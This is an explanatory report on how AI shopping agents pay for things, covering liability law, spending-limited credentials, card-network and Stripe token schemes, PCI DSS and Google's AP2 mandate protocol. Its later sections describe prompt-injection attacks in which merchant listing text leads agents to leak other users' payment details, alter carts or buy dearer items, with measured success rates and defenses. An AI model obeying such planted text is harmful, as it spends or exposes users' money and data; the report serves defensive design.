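Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief steals a debit card, the consumer's loss is limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and usually to $500 if they take longer. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days. Carelessness, even writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits, whereas in the EU a bank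 could call something similar gross negligence.

The consumer loses this protection if they deliberately gave the person who made the transfer the card, code or other means of access, because the transfer then does not count as unauthorized. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

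Regulation Z normally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. Under the same exception in its commentary, this limit does not apply when a cardholder gives someone the card and that person spends more than the cardholder allowed.

Neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind. Software is not a "person" under Regulation E, but the company that runs the agent is, and a bank could argue that the user gave that company access. A court could instead treat the agent as the user's tool, which would make the transfer the user's own. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet this way in the Amazon case, though that ruling concerned computer access, not payments. Either way, a user whose agent spends €900 instead of €300 probably bears the loss.

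How the law would treat a payment caused by prompt injection is harder to predict. Both commentaries treat a payment as unauthorized when a criminal obtained the card or other means of access through fraud, and a victim could argue that the attacker really started the payment. The bank could reply that the user willingly gave the agent access and that the agent made the payment.

The table assumes the agent held the user's payment details, except in the last row, where the user approved the payment on their phone.

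| What happened | EU under PSD2 | US debit card | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the details from the agent and uses them | Bank refunds first, and can recover the money if it proves gross negligence | Bank bears most or all of it if the user reports it promptly | User pays at most $50 |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| The agent spends €900 despite a €300 limit | Unsettled | Probably the user | Probably the user |
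| The user approves €290, but the room is in the wrong city | Probably the user | Probably the user | Probably the user |

Only the first row follows fairly directly from existing rules. The "probably" entries apply general rules to a situation their drafters did not consider. The user might still have a claim against the hotel or the AI company under other law. A US user who stops trusting an agent should also tell the bank, because revoking permission in the agent's own settings doesn't end the user's liability under the commentaries.

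## Giving the agent a payment credential with limits

An agent can pay for a hotel room with the user's own card number or with a substitute that has a lower spending limit, works at fewer merchants, or expires sooner. These limits make the substitute less useful to a thief.

### Four credentials compared

| Credential | Who issues it | Who can read it | Limits | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
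| Real card number | The user's bank | The agent, the hotel and anyone with the agent's logs | The credit limit and the bank's fraud checks | Spend at any shop until the bank blocks the card |
| Virtual card | The bank or another card issuer | The same parties | An amount and an expiry date, sometimes one merchant or one use | Spend whatever the limits still allow |
| Network token for an agent | Visa or Mastercard, at the request of the company behind the agent | The agent's software, the hotel and its payment company | An amount and an end time, plus a one-time code for each payment | Very little without the one-time code |
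| Shared Payment Token | The company behind the agent, through Stripe | That company and the hotel | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Nothing, except perhaps place an order with that seller |

A virtual card is a separate card number linked to the user's account. Corpay, which sells virtual cards to businesses, advises limiting the amount, the merchant or type of merchant, and the expiry date when the card is issued, and allowing only a single use for the most protection. The agent can enter the number on the hotel's site like any other card number, without special support from the hotel, but an agent that types the number can also leak it.

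A network token is also a substitute number, but the card network issues it and routes it like a card number. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security rules, explains in *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* that it isn't feasible to work out the real number from the token. A payment also needs a cryptogram, which is a code that works for one payment, or some other control on where the token works. Someone who copies only the token's number therefore shouldn't be able to pay with it.

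### Visa Intelligent Commerce, step by step

Visa's scheme for agents is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. The company behind an agent must register with Visa, which checks the agent's signature each time the agent's software requests a payment credential. The user enrolls a card once, typically by entering a one-time code from the bank, and creates a passkey for later approvals.

Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes how a purchase works. Cybersource is a payment company that Visa owns. For the hotel booking, the steps would be:

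1. The user asks for a hotel in Lisbon for at most €300 and verifies their identity to approve the request.
2. The agent's software sends Cybersource a purchase instruction. It contains a description, an end time and a threshold of €300, above which the payment should be declined. Cybersource replies with an instruction number.
3. The agent shows the user some rooms. The user picks the €240 room and chooses a card.
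4. The software asks for a payment credential. It quotes the instruction number and gives the hotel's name, country and web address, and the price.
5. Cybersource returns the credential, and the software uses it to pay the hotel.
6. The software reports the payment, and Cybersource marks it as completed.

Here the user is still present to choose the room. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from a company that stores card data for developers, describes a looser arrangement on the same Visa scheme. The user approves an instruction with a passkey, such as spending up to $500 to "plan and book a trip to Europe". Until the instruction expires, the developer's server can collect a one-time card number, expiry date and security code for a particular shop. In Europe, approving a maximum in advance does not by itself satisfy the dynamic linking requirement.

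The merchant's name is optional in step 2 and required only in step 4, so a hijacked agent could get the user to approve "a hotel in Lisbon" and then request a credential for a different shop. Cybersource says the instruction lets it verify that the agent is doing what the customer asked, but doesn't explain how it would compare a free-text description with a purchase. In Basis Theory's version, the approval screen shows either the description or the merchant's name. A developer who already knows which hotel the user wants should supply its name.

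The limits also have to be tight to be useful. Cybersource's sample instruction sets the threshold at $10,000, and its sample credential request is for one-time data that stays valid for 10,080 minutes (a week). A developer who copied these values would get limits that restrict very little. For the hotel, a threshold of €240 and a validity of a few minutes would be enough.

Mastercard's Agent Pay has a similar structure. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can pay, then lets it use "agentic tokens" that identify the payment as coming from an agent. Shops can recognize approved agents through Web Bot Auth, a standard for signing an agent's web requests. The company that delivers the shop's web pages can check the signature, so the shop doesn't have to write any code.

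### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol sets rules for completing a purchase between an agent and a merchant. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the payment step, in which the card details go directly to the merchant's payment company, which returns a token for that one purchase. The payment company Stripe made the first compatible token, the Shared Payment Token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* labels the feature a private preview, so not every merchant can use it yet.

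Applied to the hotel booking, the process looks like this:

1. The user saves a card with the company behind the agent, which keeps it in its Stripe account.
2. The agent fills in the hotel's checkout, and the hotel returns a total of €240.
3. The user confirms. The company's server asks Stripe for a token for this card, this hotel and this amount.
4. The server sends the token to the hotel as it completes the checkout.
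5. The hotel gives the token to Stripe and receives the payment.
6. Stripe tells both the hotel and the company that the hotel has used the token.

The hotel can see the card's brand and last four digits, but not the full number. It may also see Stripe's estimates of the risk that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it. The company can revoke the token at any time, after which the hotel can't create a payment with it. The model only needs the result of the payment (success or failure), so it never has to receive the card or the token.

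OpenAI and Stripe describe the limits in slightly different fields:

| Limit | In OpenAI's specification | In Stripe's token | For the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can charge | merchant_id | seller_details | The hotel |
| How much | max_amount, currency | max_amount, currency | 24000 euro cents |
| Until when | expires_at | expires_at | An hour from now |
| For which order | checkout_session_id | external_id (optional) | This booking |
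| How often | reason, always "one_time" | No separate field | Once |

Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* shows that Stripe records how much the seller has captured so far. This suggests that the maximum applies to the total, so a hotel couldn't take €240 twice. The sample token has a $10 maximum and expires after 24 hours.

Stripe uses the word "agent" for the whole application that buys on the user's behalf, which obscures the choice between letting the model create the payment token and leaving that to ordinary code. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* contains the application's secret Stripe key, a reference to the stored card, the seller and the maximum amount. If the model can fill in that request freely, planted text could make it issue a €3,000 token to an attacker's shop, and Stripe would enforce the limits the attacker chose. Ordinary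 code outside the model should therefore create the token and copy the hotel and the price from what the user confirmed. That code is a broker, and its Stripe key needs the same protection as any other broker's secrets, because whoever steals the key could presumably issue tokens for every card in the account.

### The most a thief can take

The maximum loss from a stolen credential is:

L = min(A, C, n × c)

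A is the credit available on the account, C is the cap on total spending, n is the number of payments the credential allows, and c is the cap on each payment. A limit that doesn't exist counts as infinite. Suppose the user has €5,000 of available credit:

| Stolen credential | Calculation | Most a thief could take before the booking | Most a thief could take after the hotel has charged €240 |
|---|---|---|---|
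| Real card | min(5,000, ∞, ∞) | €5,000 | €4,760 |
| Virtual card with a €300 total cap | min(5,000, 300, ∞) | €300 | €60 |
| Single-use token for €240 at one hotel | min(5,000, 240, 1 × 240) | €240 | €0 |

These are ceilings, since the bank may block some of the thief's payments or refund the user afterward.

Using the virtual card instead of the real card cuts the maximum loss by 94%. Using the token instead of the virtual card cuts it by only another €60, but restricting the token to one hotel helps more than that reduction does. A thief can't turn the token into cash or goods elsewhere. The thief would have to order something from the same hotel before the user's booking goes through, and even that fails if the hotel's payment company ties the token to a single checkout.

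The virtual card's €300 limit has to cap total spending. If it applies to each payment, a thief could make sixteen payments of €300 and one of €200, which again adds up to €5,000. A monthly cap would allow the same loss, but more slowly.

Suppose a company runs agents for many people and handles a million bookings, and one in 5,000 leaks the credential, the rate assumed earlier for passwords. Those 200 leaks could cost up to €1 million with real cards, €60,000 with the virtual cards and €48,000 with the tokens. To reduce the loss on real cards as much as the virtual card's cap does, the company would have to make its model leak about seventeen times less often.

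### A wrong purchase under the cap

The virtual card would still pay for the €290 non-refundable room in the wrong city, and restricting it to one merchant may not help if the same chain owns both hotels. A token for exactly €240 would block the €290 charge, but only if the software created the token for the right room.

Visa (2026) tested how well 22 models from 12 laboratories choose products, using 15 shopping challenges such as buying a television or a laptop. The model had to find out what the customer needed through conversation, and buy nothing if nothing was suitable. Even with no attacker involved, the models passed only 57.2% of attempts on average. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. A model also failed if it picked a suitable product without learning enough to justify the choice, so not every failure was a wrong purchase.

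The credential request in Visa's scheme has fields for the product, cancellation policy and refund policy, but Cybersource lists them as optional. Developers should fill them in and show them to the user.

### Repeat charges, deposits and refunds

Cybersource's sample instruction contains a field that marks the purchase as weekly. If an agent set that field for a €300 purchase and the threshold applied to each payment, the user could lose €15,600 in a year. Stripe's token has an optional setting that lets the seller reuse the payment method later. For one hotel stay, the developer should leave both out.

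A limit can also be too tight, because hotels often need more than the quoted price. If the hotel charges €240 for the room and then tries to block a €100 deposit at check-in, the virtual card would decline the deposit because the €340 total exceeds its limit. The hotel would also have already used the single-use token. A small test charge before the booking could also use up a card number that works only once.

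If the hotel has the user's real card on file, it can add minibar charges to the bill without asking for anything. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD) after authorization not permitted*, additional charges in the travel industry don't require the card's security code if the cardholder has agreed to them. Withholding the code from the hotel therefore doesn't protect the user against later charges. A capped credential does limit them, but it may lead to a dispute at the front desk.

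The agent should use the limited credential for the room, and the user should present their own card for the deposit on arrival. Raising the cap to €500 for every booking would also avoid the argument, but it would give a thief or a confused agent another €200 to spend. Some hotels ask to see the card used for the booking, and a virtual card has no plastic version to show, so the user should check the hotel's policy beforehand.

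Refunds are simpler with Stripe's token because Stripe treats them as though the user had given the hotel the card directly. A refund to a virtual card may arrive after the card has expired, so the developer should check that the issuer will still pass it on to the user's account. The developer should also check whether a refund restores the spending limit. If it does, an agent could spend €240, get it back and then spend up to €300 somewhere else.

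### Hotels that only accept a typed card number

A Shared Payment Token doesn't work at a hotel that takes payment only through a web form with card fields. A virtual card does, as does the one-time card number that Basis Theory obtains through Visa. Mastercard's comparable credential, which Fourez calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code, also fits into standard card fields. Stripe can also give agents network tokens from Visa or Mastercard. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe's Viraj Gupta says that these tokens work anywhere those cards are accepted. They let an agent buy from far more sellers than a single-seller token does, but a hijacked agent could also spend at any of those sellers.

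Typing the number into a checkout page brings back the risk of disclosure. Basis Theory describes its credential as usable once, at the specified merchant. It does not say whether Visa would decline the credential at another shop, so a cautious designer should assume that a thief who uses it first could spend the full amount. The designer can reduce the risk by requesting the number only when the checkout page is open and having a broker enter it, as 1Password does with passwords.

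Availability is the bigger obstacle for the hotel example. Basis Theory supports consumer Visa cards from most US banks, but not business or JPMorgan Chase-branded cards. It warns that cards from other countries may enroll and then fail at purchase, and it offers Mastercard only through a waiting list. A European user whose agent has to fill in an ordinary card form will probably need a virtual card from their own bank.

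### Card data in the context and logs

The card brands require businesses that store, process or transmit card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* makes clear that using AI removes none of these obligations. If a user's card number enters the agent's context, the standard applies to the systems that handle that context. These probably include the systems of the company that runs the model, even if it has no other part in the payment.

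The rule for the security code printed on the card is the strictest. Apart from card issuers and the companies that support them, no business may store the code after authorization, even if the code is encrypted or the business doesn't have the card number. The Council explains that a criminal could use a customer's email address to match a code stolen from one merchant with a card number stolen from another. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 3.3.1* adds that authorization ends when the merchant receives an answer, such as an approval or a decline. If an agent types the code into the hotel's form and its software keeps a transcript that includes the code, the transcript violates the rule as soon as the payment goes through.

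A context that exists only in working memory may be acceptable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* mentions new guidance on keeping such data in non-persistent memory. According to The Art of Service's summary, the business needs a legitimate reason, must clear the memory once that reason ends, and must never let the data reach permanent storage. An agent product can easily break the last condition by saving conversations, screenshots, or debugging and error logs. PCI DSS guidance lists these logs among the places to search for stored magnetic-stripe data, and the same search makes sense for security codes.

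The Council also wants businesses to log enough to audit an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible. If the prompts contain security codes, this conflicts with the requirement to keep those codes out of logs. A business could remove the codes before saving anything, but a filter may miss a code in a screenshot or one the model wrote out in words. Keeping the codes out of the model's context satisfies both requirements.

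The standard still covers some substitutes for real card numbers. In 2021, the Council confirmed in *Does PCI DSS apply to virtual (electronic-only) PANs?* that it covers virtual card numbers like physical ones. In *Does PCI DSS apply to one-time or single-use PANs?*, published the same year, the Council left single-use numbers to each card brand's rules. So a developer who gives the agent a virtual card limits the user's loss but may still have to protect the agent's logs as card data. Systems that handle only network tokens have lighter duties, as long as they aren't connected to systems that hold real card numbers.

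In OpenAI's specification, the token that the payment company returns is outside the scope of PCI DSS, but the request that creates it contains card data. OpenAI therefore allows direct integration only for payment companies and for merchants at Level 1, which has the most demanding PCI DSS assessment. The payment company Adyen also requires Level 1 compliance from agent platforms that use its version. A small developer can avoid most of this compliance work by letting a company such as Stripe collect and store the card.

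Broadly in line with the loss calculation, the *AI Principles* advise businesses to consider giving AI systems payment tokens or single-use card numbers, and to limit the total spending, the number of payments, the merchant and how long the credential lasts.

### How much agents pay so far

Agents still make few payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that people had adopted AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). In late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that purchases between businesses show promise but overall volumes remain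 low.

The number of partners doesn't measure how safe the payments are. Early fraud rates would also be hard to interpret, because criminals have little reason to attack a payment method that hardly anyone uses. Even 1,000 agent payments with no fraud would be consistent with a true fraud rate of 0.3%.

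## Proving what the user agreed to buy

A €300 card limit caps what a thief or a confused agent can spend, but it doesn't show that the user wanted this room. If the user disputes the charge, the bank sees only a valid card, a real hotel and an amount under the limit. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, adds mandates, which are signed statements of what the user approved. An agent needs a valid mandate to get a payment token. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away.

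### Five roles and one shared hash

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. One company may play several of them.

| Role | In the hotel booking | Main duty | May it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The user's agent | Finds the room and assembles the mandates | Yes |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen, for example in a phone app | Shows the mandates to the user and gets consent | No |
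| Credential provider | The user's digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token | Yes, but not for the checks |
| Merchant | The hotel | Checks the checkout mandate and completes the booking | Yes, but not for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | The hotel's payment company | Checks that the token is for this booking and takes the money | Yes, but not for the checks |

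The checkout mandate authorizes the booking and goes to the hotel. The payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment company and sometimes the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the wallet receives the payee and the amount but doesn't have to receive the user's choice of room.

Both mandates have to refer to the same booking. The hotel therefore signs a record of the booking, called the checkout, and each mandate contains a hash of that signed record:

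checkout_hash = transaction_id = BASE64URL(SHA-256(signed checkout))

The checkout's hash is called checkout_hash in the checkout mandate and transaction_id in the payment mandate. If the hotel changes the price after the user approves, it has to sign a new checkout, and neither mandate matches the new hash. For the same reason, someone who steals the payment mandate can't use it to pay for another booking.

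### When the user approves the final booking

In what AP2 calls the human-present flow, the user sees the finished booking before paying. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the hotel booking would go like this:

1. The agent finds the €240 room, and the hotel signs a checkout for it.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards from a list that the wallet provides.
3. The agent assembles both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
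4. The trusted surface shows their contents. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the current booking.
7. The hotel's payment company checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the €240.
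8. The hotel and its payment company return signed receipts.

These mandates are "closed", meaning they cover one exact purchase. The payment mandate names one payee and one amount, as dynamic linking also requires. As with approval in a bank's app, the user can catch a booking in the wrong city only if the screen shows the city, and AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to other standards.

### When the user signs limits and leaves

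In the human-not-present flow, the user signs "open" mandates that contain limits, which AP2 calls constraints. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints on what the agent may buy, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight on how it may pay. For the hotel, the user might sign these:

| Mandate | Constraint | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
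| Checkout | allowed_merchants | Hotel Example | The hotel |
| Checkout | line_items | One room with the ID LIS-DBL-1203-FLEX | The hotel |
| Payment | amount_range | At most 30000 euro cents | The wallet |
| Payment | allowed_payees | Hotel Example | The wallet |
| Payment | allowed_payment_instruments | The card ending in 1881 | The wallet |
| Payment | reference | Hash of the open checkout mandate | The hotel's payment company |

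The booking then has two stages:

1. The agent drafts these limits. The trusted surface shows them to the user, gets a fingerprint and signs the open mandates, which include the agent's public key and an expiry time.
2. The user leaves.
3. At three in the morning, the agent finds the room for €240, and the hotel signs a checkout.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its private key.
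5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet, which checks the payment limits and returns a token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the hotel, which checks the checkout limits. Payment then proceeds as before.

If the hotel or the wallet can't tell whether the booking meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final version.

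AP2 has no constraint for the dates of a stay, the city or the cancellation terms. The execution_date constraint covers the day of the payment, not the day of arrival. In the example, the room's ID therefore has to specify the city, the dates and free cancellation, which works only if the hotel issues IDs that specific. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, but the hotel then needs code to evaluate them. Without the line_items constraint, the €290 non-refundable room would pass every check if the same company owned both hotels.

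The ID also creates a risk when the user reviews the limits, because the hotel compares only the ID but the user will probably read the title next to it. A hijacked agent could pair the ID of the non-refundable room with the title "Lisbon, free cancellation". To prevent this, the trusted surface should get the title from the hotel, not from the agent.

The hotel is also responsible for checking the limits on what the agent may buy. A dishonest hotel could skip that check, and the wallet couldn't detect this because it doesn't receive the room details. Someone would discover the violation only by rechecking the checkout mandate in a dispute. Only the limits on amount and payee are therefore dependable against a dishonest hotel. The payee limit is weaker on a travel site that collects the money itself, since every hotel on the site then has the same payee.

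Developers also have to be careful with units. AP2 defines amount_range in cents, although one of its examples contains 100.50. The budget constraint, which caps total spending on repeated purchases, appears to use whole euros or dollars, so someone who enters 30000 to mean €300 would probably allow €30,000.

### Stopping an agent from using a mandate twice

A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. Each closed mandate the agent signs contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can attach the closed mandate to different limits. The hotel must compare the checkout hash with its latest checkout, which stops anyone from reusing an old approval for a new booking.

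A hijacked agent is harder to stop because it has the signing key. As with an access token, a limit on each booking doesn't cap the total, so the agent could sign several bookings under one open mandate. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the agent from signing a second purchase until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. But this rule applies to the part of the agent that runs on a language model, which AP2 says not to trust. Wallets, card networks and payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but aren't required to. A designer should choose a wallet that rejects them, and should keep the agent's key in ordinary code that signs only once.

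One proposed addition, Zero-Trust Runtime Verification, ties each mandate to its transaction with a random number that works once. It adds about 3.8 milliseconds.

### Forty-eight threats, eight of them high

The signatures protect a mandate only after someone has drafted it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines everything around that step, including the messages between agents, the tools they call and the services they share, and lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2. Ten involve misleading the agent about what to buy, nine involve impersonating a party, thirteen involve corrupting software or merchant discovery, nine involve reusing or mixing up transactions, and seven involve hiding who was responsible.

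They scored each threat with this formula:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2

C is a standard severity score for software flaws, from 0 to 10. A, also from 0 to 10, adds up ten agent features that can make an attack worse, such as autonomy and tool use. The factor 0.97 applies to attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has seen in real use. Poisoning the agent's context before it drafts a mandate has C = 8.3 and A = 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. Scores of 7.0 or more count as high, and eight threats reached that level in at least one type of deployment. Reuse of a mandate counts as medium, with a score of 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several.

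Aviv and colleagues then demonstrated all eight high threats in five attacks:

| What the attacker does | Result | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant supplies misleading terms after an update has weakened the agent's consent check | A user who wanted to spend $50 signs a limit of $80 with no restriction on the payee | Compare the limits with the request in ordinary code, and show the exact maximum |
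| A competitor runs a tool with almost the same name as the real one | The competitor learns transaction numbers and gets the wallet to act on them | Tie each tool name to one server, and verify the caller's role |
| A shop sends other shops' reference numbers to a wallet service they all use | The shop receives a payment token that belongs to a rival's customer | Record which shop each token belongs to |
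| An attacker gives the agent an address that differs by one character | The purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses its replay protection | Accept only the exact address, and refuse the old version |
| A fraudster with a stolen card has an agent report false fraud signals | The wallet and the payment company skip an identity check | Accept only signed signals from an approved source |

Four of the five attacks exploit ordinary software errors, which a better model wouldn't fix. The last attack also shows that Google's reference code departs from the AP2 specification. AP2 describes the fraud signals as data that the trusted surface collects, but the code lets the shopping agent write them.

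The scores assume that a deployment has no defenses, and they measure severity, not how often an attack would happen. They seem reproducible, since eight other experts applied the same method to a sample of the threats and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original. The attacks are less certain to work elsewhere, because the researchers could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to test and ran them on a system they had built.

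### Three effects of a dishonest listing

A merchant's product descriptions are the easiest way to influence a shopping agent. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reported that prompt injection could change which product an AP2 agent preferred and expose another user's data. The test was small, with ten trials of a single task (buying basketball shoes) on AP2 version 0.1.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test of the version 0.2 sample code. The attacker is a merchant that controls the text and order of its own listings and the contents of any cart it signs. All three attacks work through the listing text.

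| What the agent does | Model | Success rate | Trace for software to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 cases | The request names someone else's account |
| Alters the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 cases | The cart differs from what the shop displayed |
| Chooses a dearer product because of a false factual claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 cases | None |

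The "payment details" are labels such as a card's brand and last four digits, not full card numbers. The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the factual claim succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model. They also come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording, as a real attacker could. Rewording alone raised the lookup attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the cart attack's from 14% to 56%.

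A well-trained model can learn to refuse the instructions in the lookup and cart attacks because they come from a listing, but the factual claim contains no instruction to refuse. In the hotel example, the listing might falsely state that the €240 room is unavailable, and the agent would reasonably pick the €290 one. The signed checkout would contain a real room at its displayed price, so every hash and signature would be correct.

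How often the factual claim worked depended heavily on the model. It worked on all seventeen Google models tested, in 23.3% to 73.3% of cases, and on GPT-5.5 in 41.1%. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%, because that model often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. A model's price and general ability did not predict how often the claim would work on it.

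How the text reaches the model also matters. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted in a false claim, but the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it read the same claim on a web page. Testing an agent only by pasting in attacks would make it look safer than it is.

### What A-VIP can block

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), which handles each of the three attacks differently.

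To protect the lookup, A-VIP stops the agent from naming an account. The agent sends only a session number, and the wallet identifies the user from the login. The wallet then returns a single-use token for one cart and one merchant, which is valid until it expires. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler rule, refusing any request for an account other than the logged-in user's, would also stop this leak. The token also protects against reuse.

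To protect the cart, A-VIP records each product's ID, price and currency when the shop displays it. It accepts the signed cart only if:

- every item and price matches the record;
- the quantity is no more than the user asked for;
- the total equals the sum of the lines;
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

These checks blocked all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and rejected no legitimate ones. That result depends on shops showing every charge in advance. A hotel that adds a city tax only at checkout would probably trigger a false alarm. Ordinary code should also keep the record, since a hijacked model could write a false one.

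The same checks correctly accepted all 68 carts in which a factual claim had changed the agent's choice, because those carts contained no inconsistencies. For this attack, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that included no budget, but none of the 8 that included one.

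A-VIP treats a stated budget as approval, so in the hotel example, a €300 limit would let the agent move from the €240 room to the €290 one without asking. This suggests that stating a budget can weaken the protection, although Louck and colleagues conclude that it removes the unnecessary prompts without doing so. Their conclusion holds only when the budget is close to the price of the cheapest suitable room. A stricter rule would make the agent ask whenever it passes over a cheaper room that meets the user's requirements, whatever the budget. Even that rule would not catch a switch to a worse room at the same price.

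A-VIP also scans listings for suspicious text, but only as a backup. Attackers who could see the scanner's verdicts and retry got 79% of the cart attacks past it, and it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in a varied test set.

### How well AP2's limits contain a hijacked agent

AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on constraints to limit the worst possible loss from attacks like these. The same reasoning favors giving an agent a card with a spending cap over relying on the model to be cautious. This approach is sensible, but it works only if someone sets the constraints.

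The version 0.2 code includes two sample shopping agents. The agent for purchases made while the user is away sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. The agent for purchases made while the user is present sets no constraints, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty. Louck and colleagues ran their attacks on this second agent.

The missing constraints don't break AP2's rules, which require a check only when there is an open mandate. When the user is present, their review of the final cart is supposed to catch mistakes. No human users took part in the tests, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how many people would have approved an altered cart. The review also comes too late to prevent the lookup attack, because the agent requests the payment details before any mandate exists. Google accepted that leak as a moderate-severity bug, and the attack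 still worked on the current sample code when the researchers wrote their paper.

To see what constraints would have changed, the researchers applied the other sample agent's two limits to altered purchases from 27 models:

| Change to the purchase | Cases | Result with the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a different payee | 634 | All blocked |
| Price rises above the displayed price | 534 | All blocked by a maximum set at the displayed price |
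| Shop adds an extra item without changing the total | 597 | None blocked |
| Agent chooses a dearer product | 567 | All blocked by a tight maximum, but not by a generous one |

AP2's claim therefore holds for the payee and the amount, if the maximum is tight and the wallet prevents repeat purchases. For the hotel, a maximum of €240 would block the €290 room, but a maximum of €300 would allow it. The line_items constraint, which this test left out, should also catch extra items, but the merchant performs that check, and in these attacks the merchant is the attacker.

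### Mandates as evidence

If the user disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts together show what each party signed. AP2 specifies how to verify them but leaves storing them and settling disputes to others. The evidence can also count against the user. If a false claim led the agent to the €290 room and the user approved it, the mandate proves the approval but does not record the false claim. In that case, a copy of the listing the agent read would help the user more.

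Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and released as an open standard in March 2026, serves a similar purpose. According to Louck and colleagues, it proves what the user authorized, which helps resolve disputes but doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In April 2026 the alliance announced that it would develop standards for trusted interactions with AI agents. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, two FIDO groups will continue work on the specification, one on agent authentication and one on payments. The documentation still describes version 0.2, so the details are likely to change.

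Merchants also have to adopt AP2, which is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them. If a hotel accepts only a typed card number, the agent can't give it a checkout mandate, so the user's protection comes from the card's limits and whatever approval screen the agent's developer provides.

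## Asking for approval and withdrawing access

A brokered login, an access token and a mandate all depend on a user approving them at some point. A hijacked agent can do a lot with one approval if prompts are too rare, but people stop reading the prompts if they appear too often. Users also need a way to withdraw approval, which is often harder than giving it.

### Which actions need fresh approval

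An action should need fresh approval if the user can't easily undo it, or if it gives the agent or anyone else access they didn't have before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is reversible, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks. For the hotel user, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
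|---|---|---|
| Searching and comparing rooms | Standing permission | Changes nothing |
| Signing in to a saved site | Standing permission until the task ends | The broker checks the address |
| Paying a known payee within a total cap | Standing permission | The cap limits the loss |
| Sending a message or personal data to a new recipient | Ask | Nobody can recall it |
| First payment to a payee | Ask | A thief is almost always a new payee |
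| Amount over the limit, or a non-refundable booking | Ask | The user may not get the money back |
| Changing a password, recovery address or saved payee | Refuse, or ask if the task requires it | Can give an attacker lasting control |

The agent would therefore ask before paying this hotel €240 for the first time, but not before paying for a second stay under the cap. A European bank might still ask the user to authenticate.

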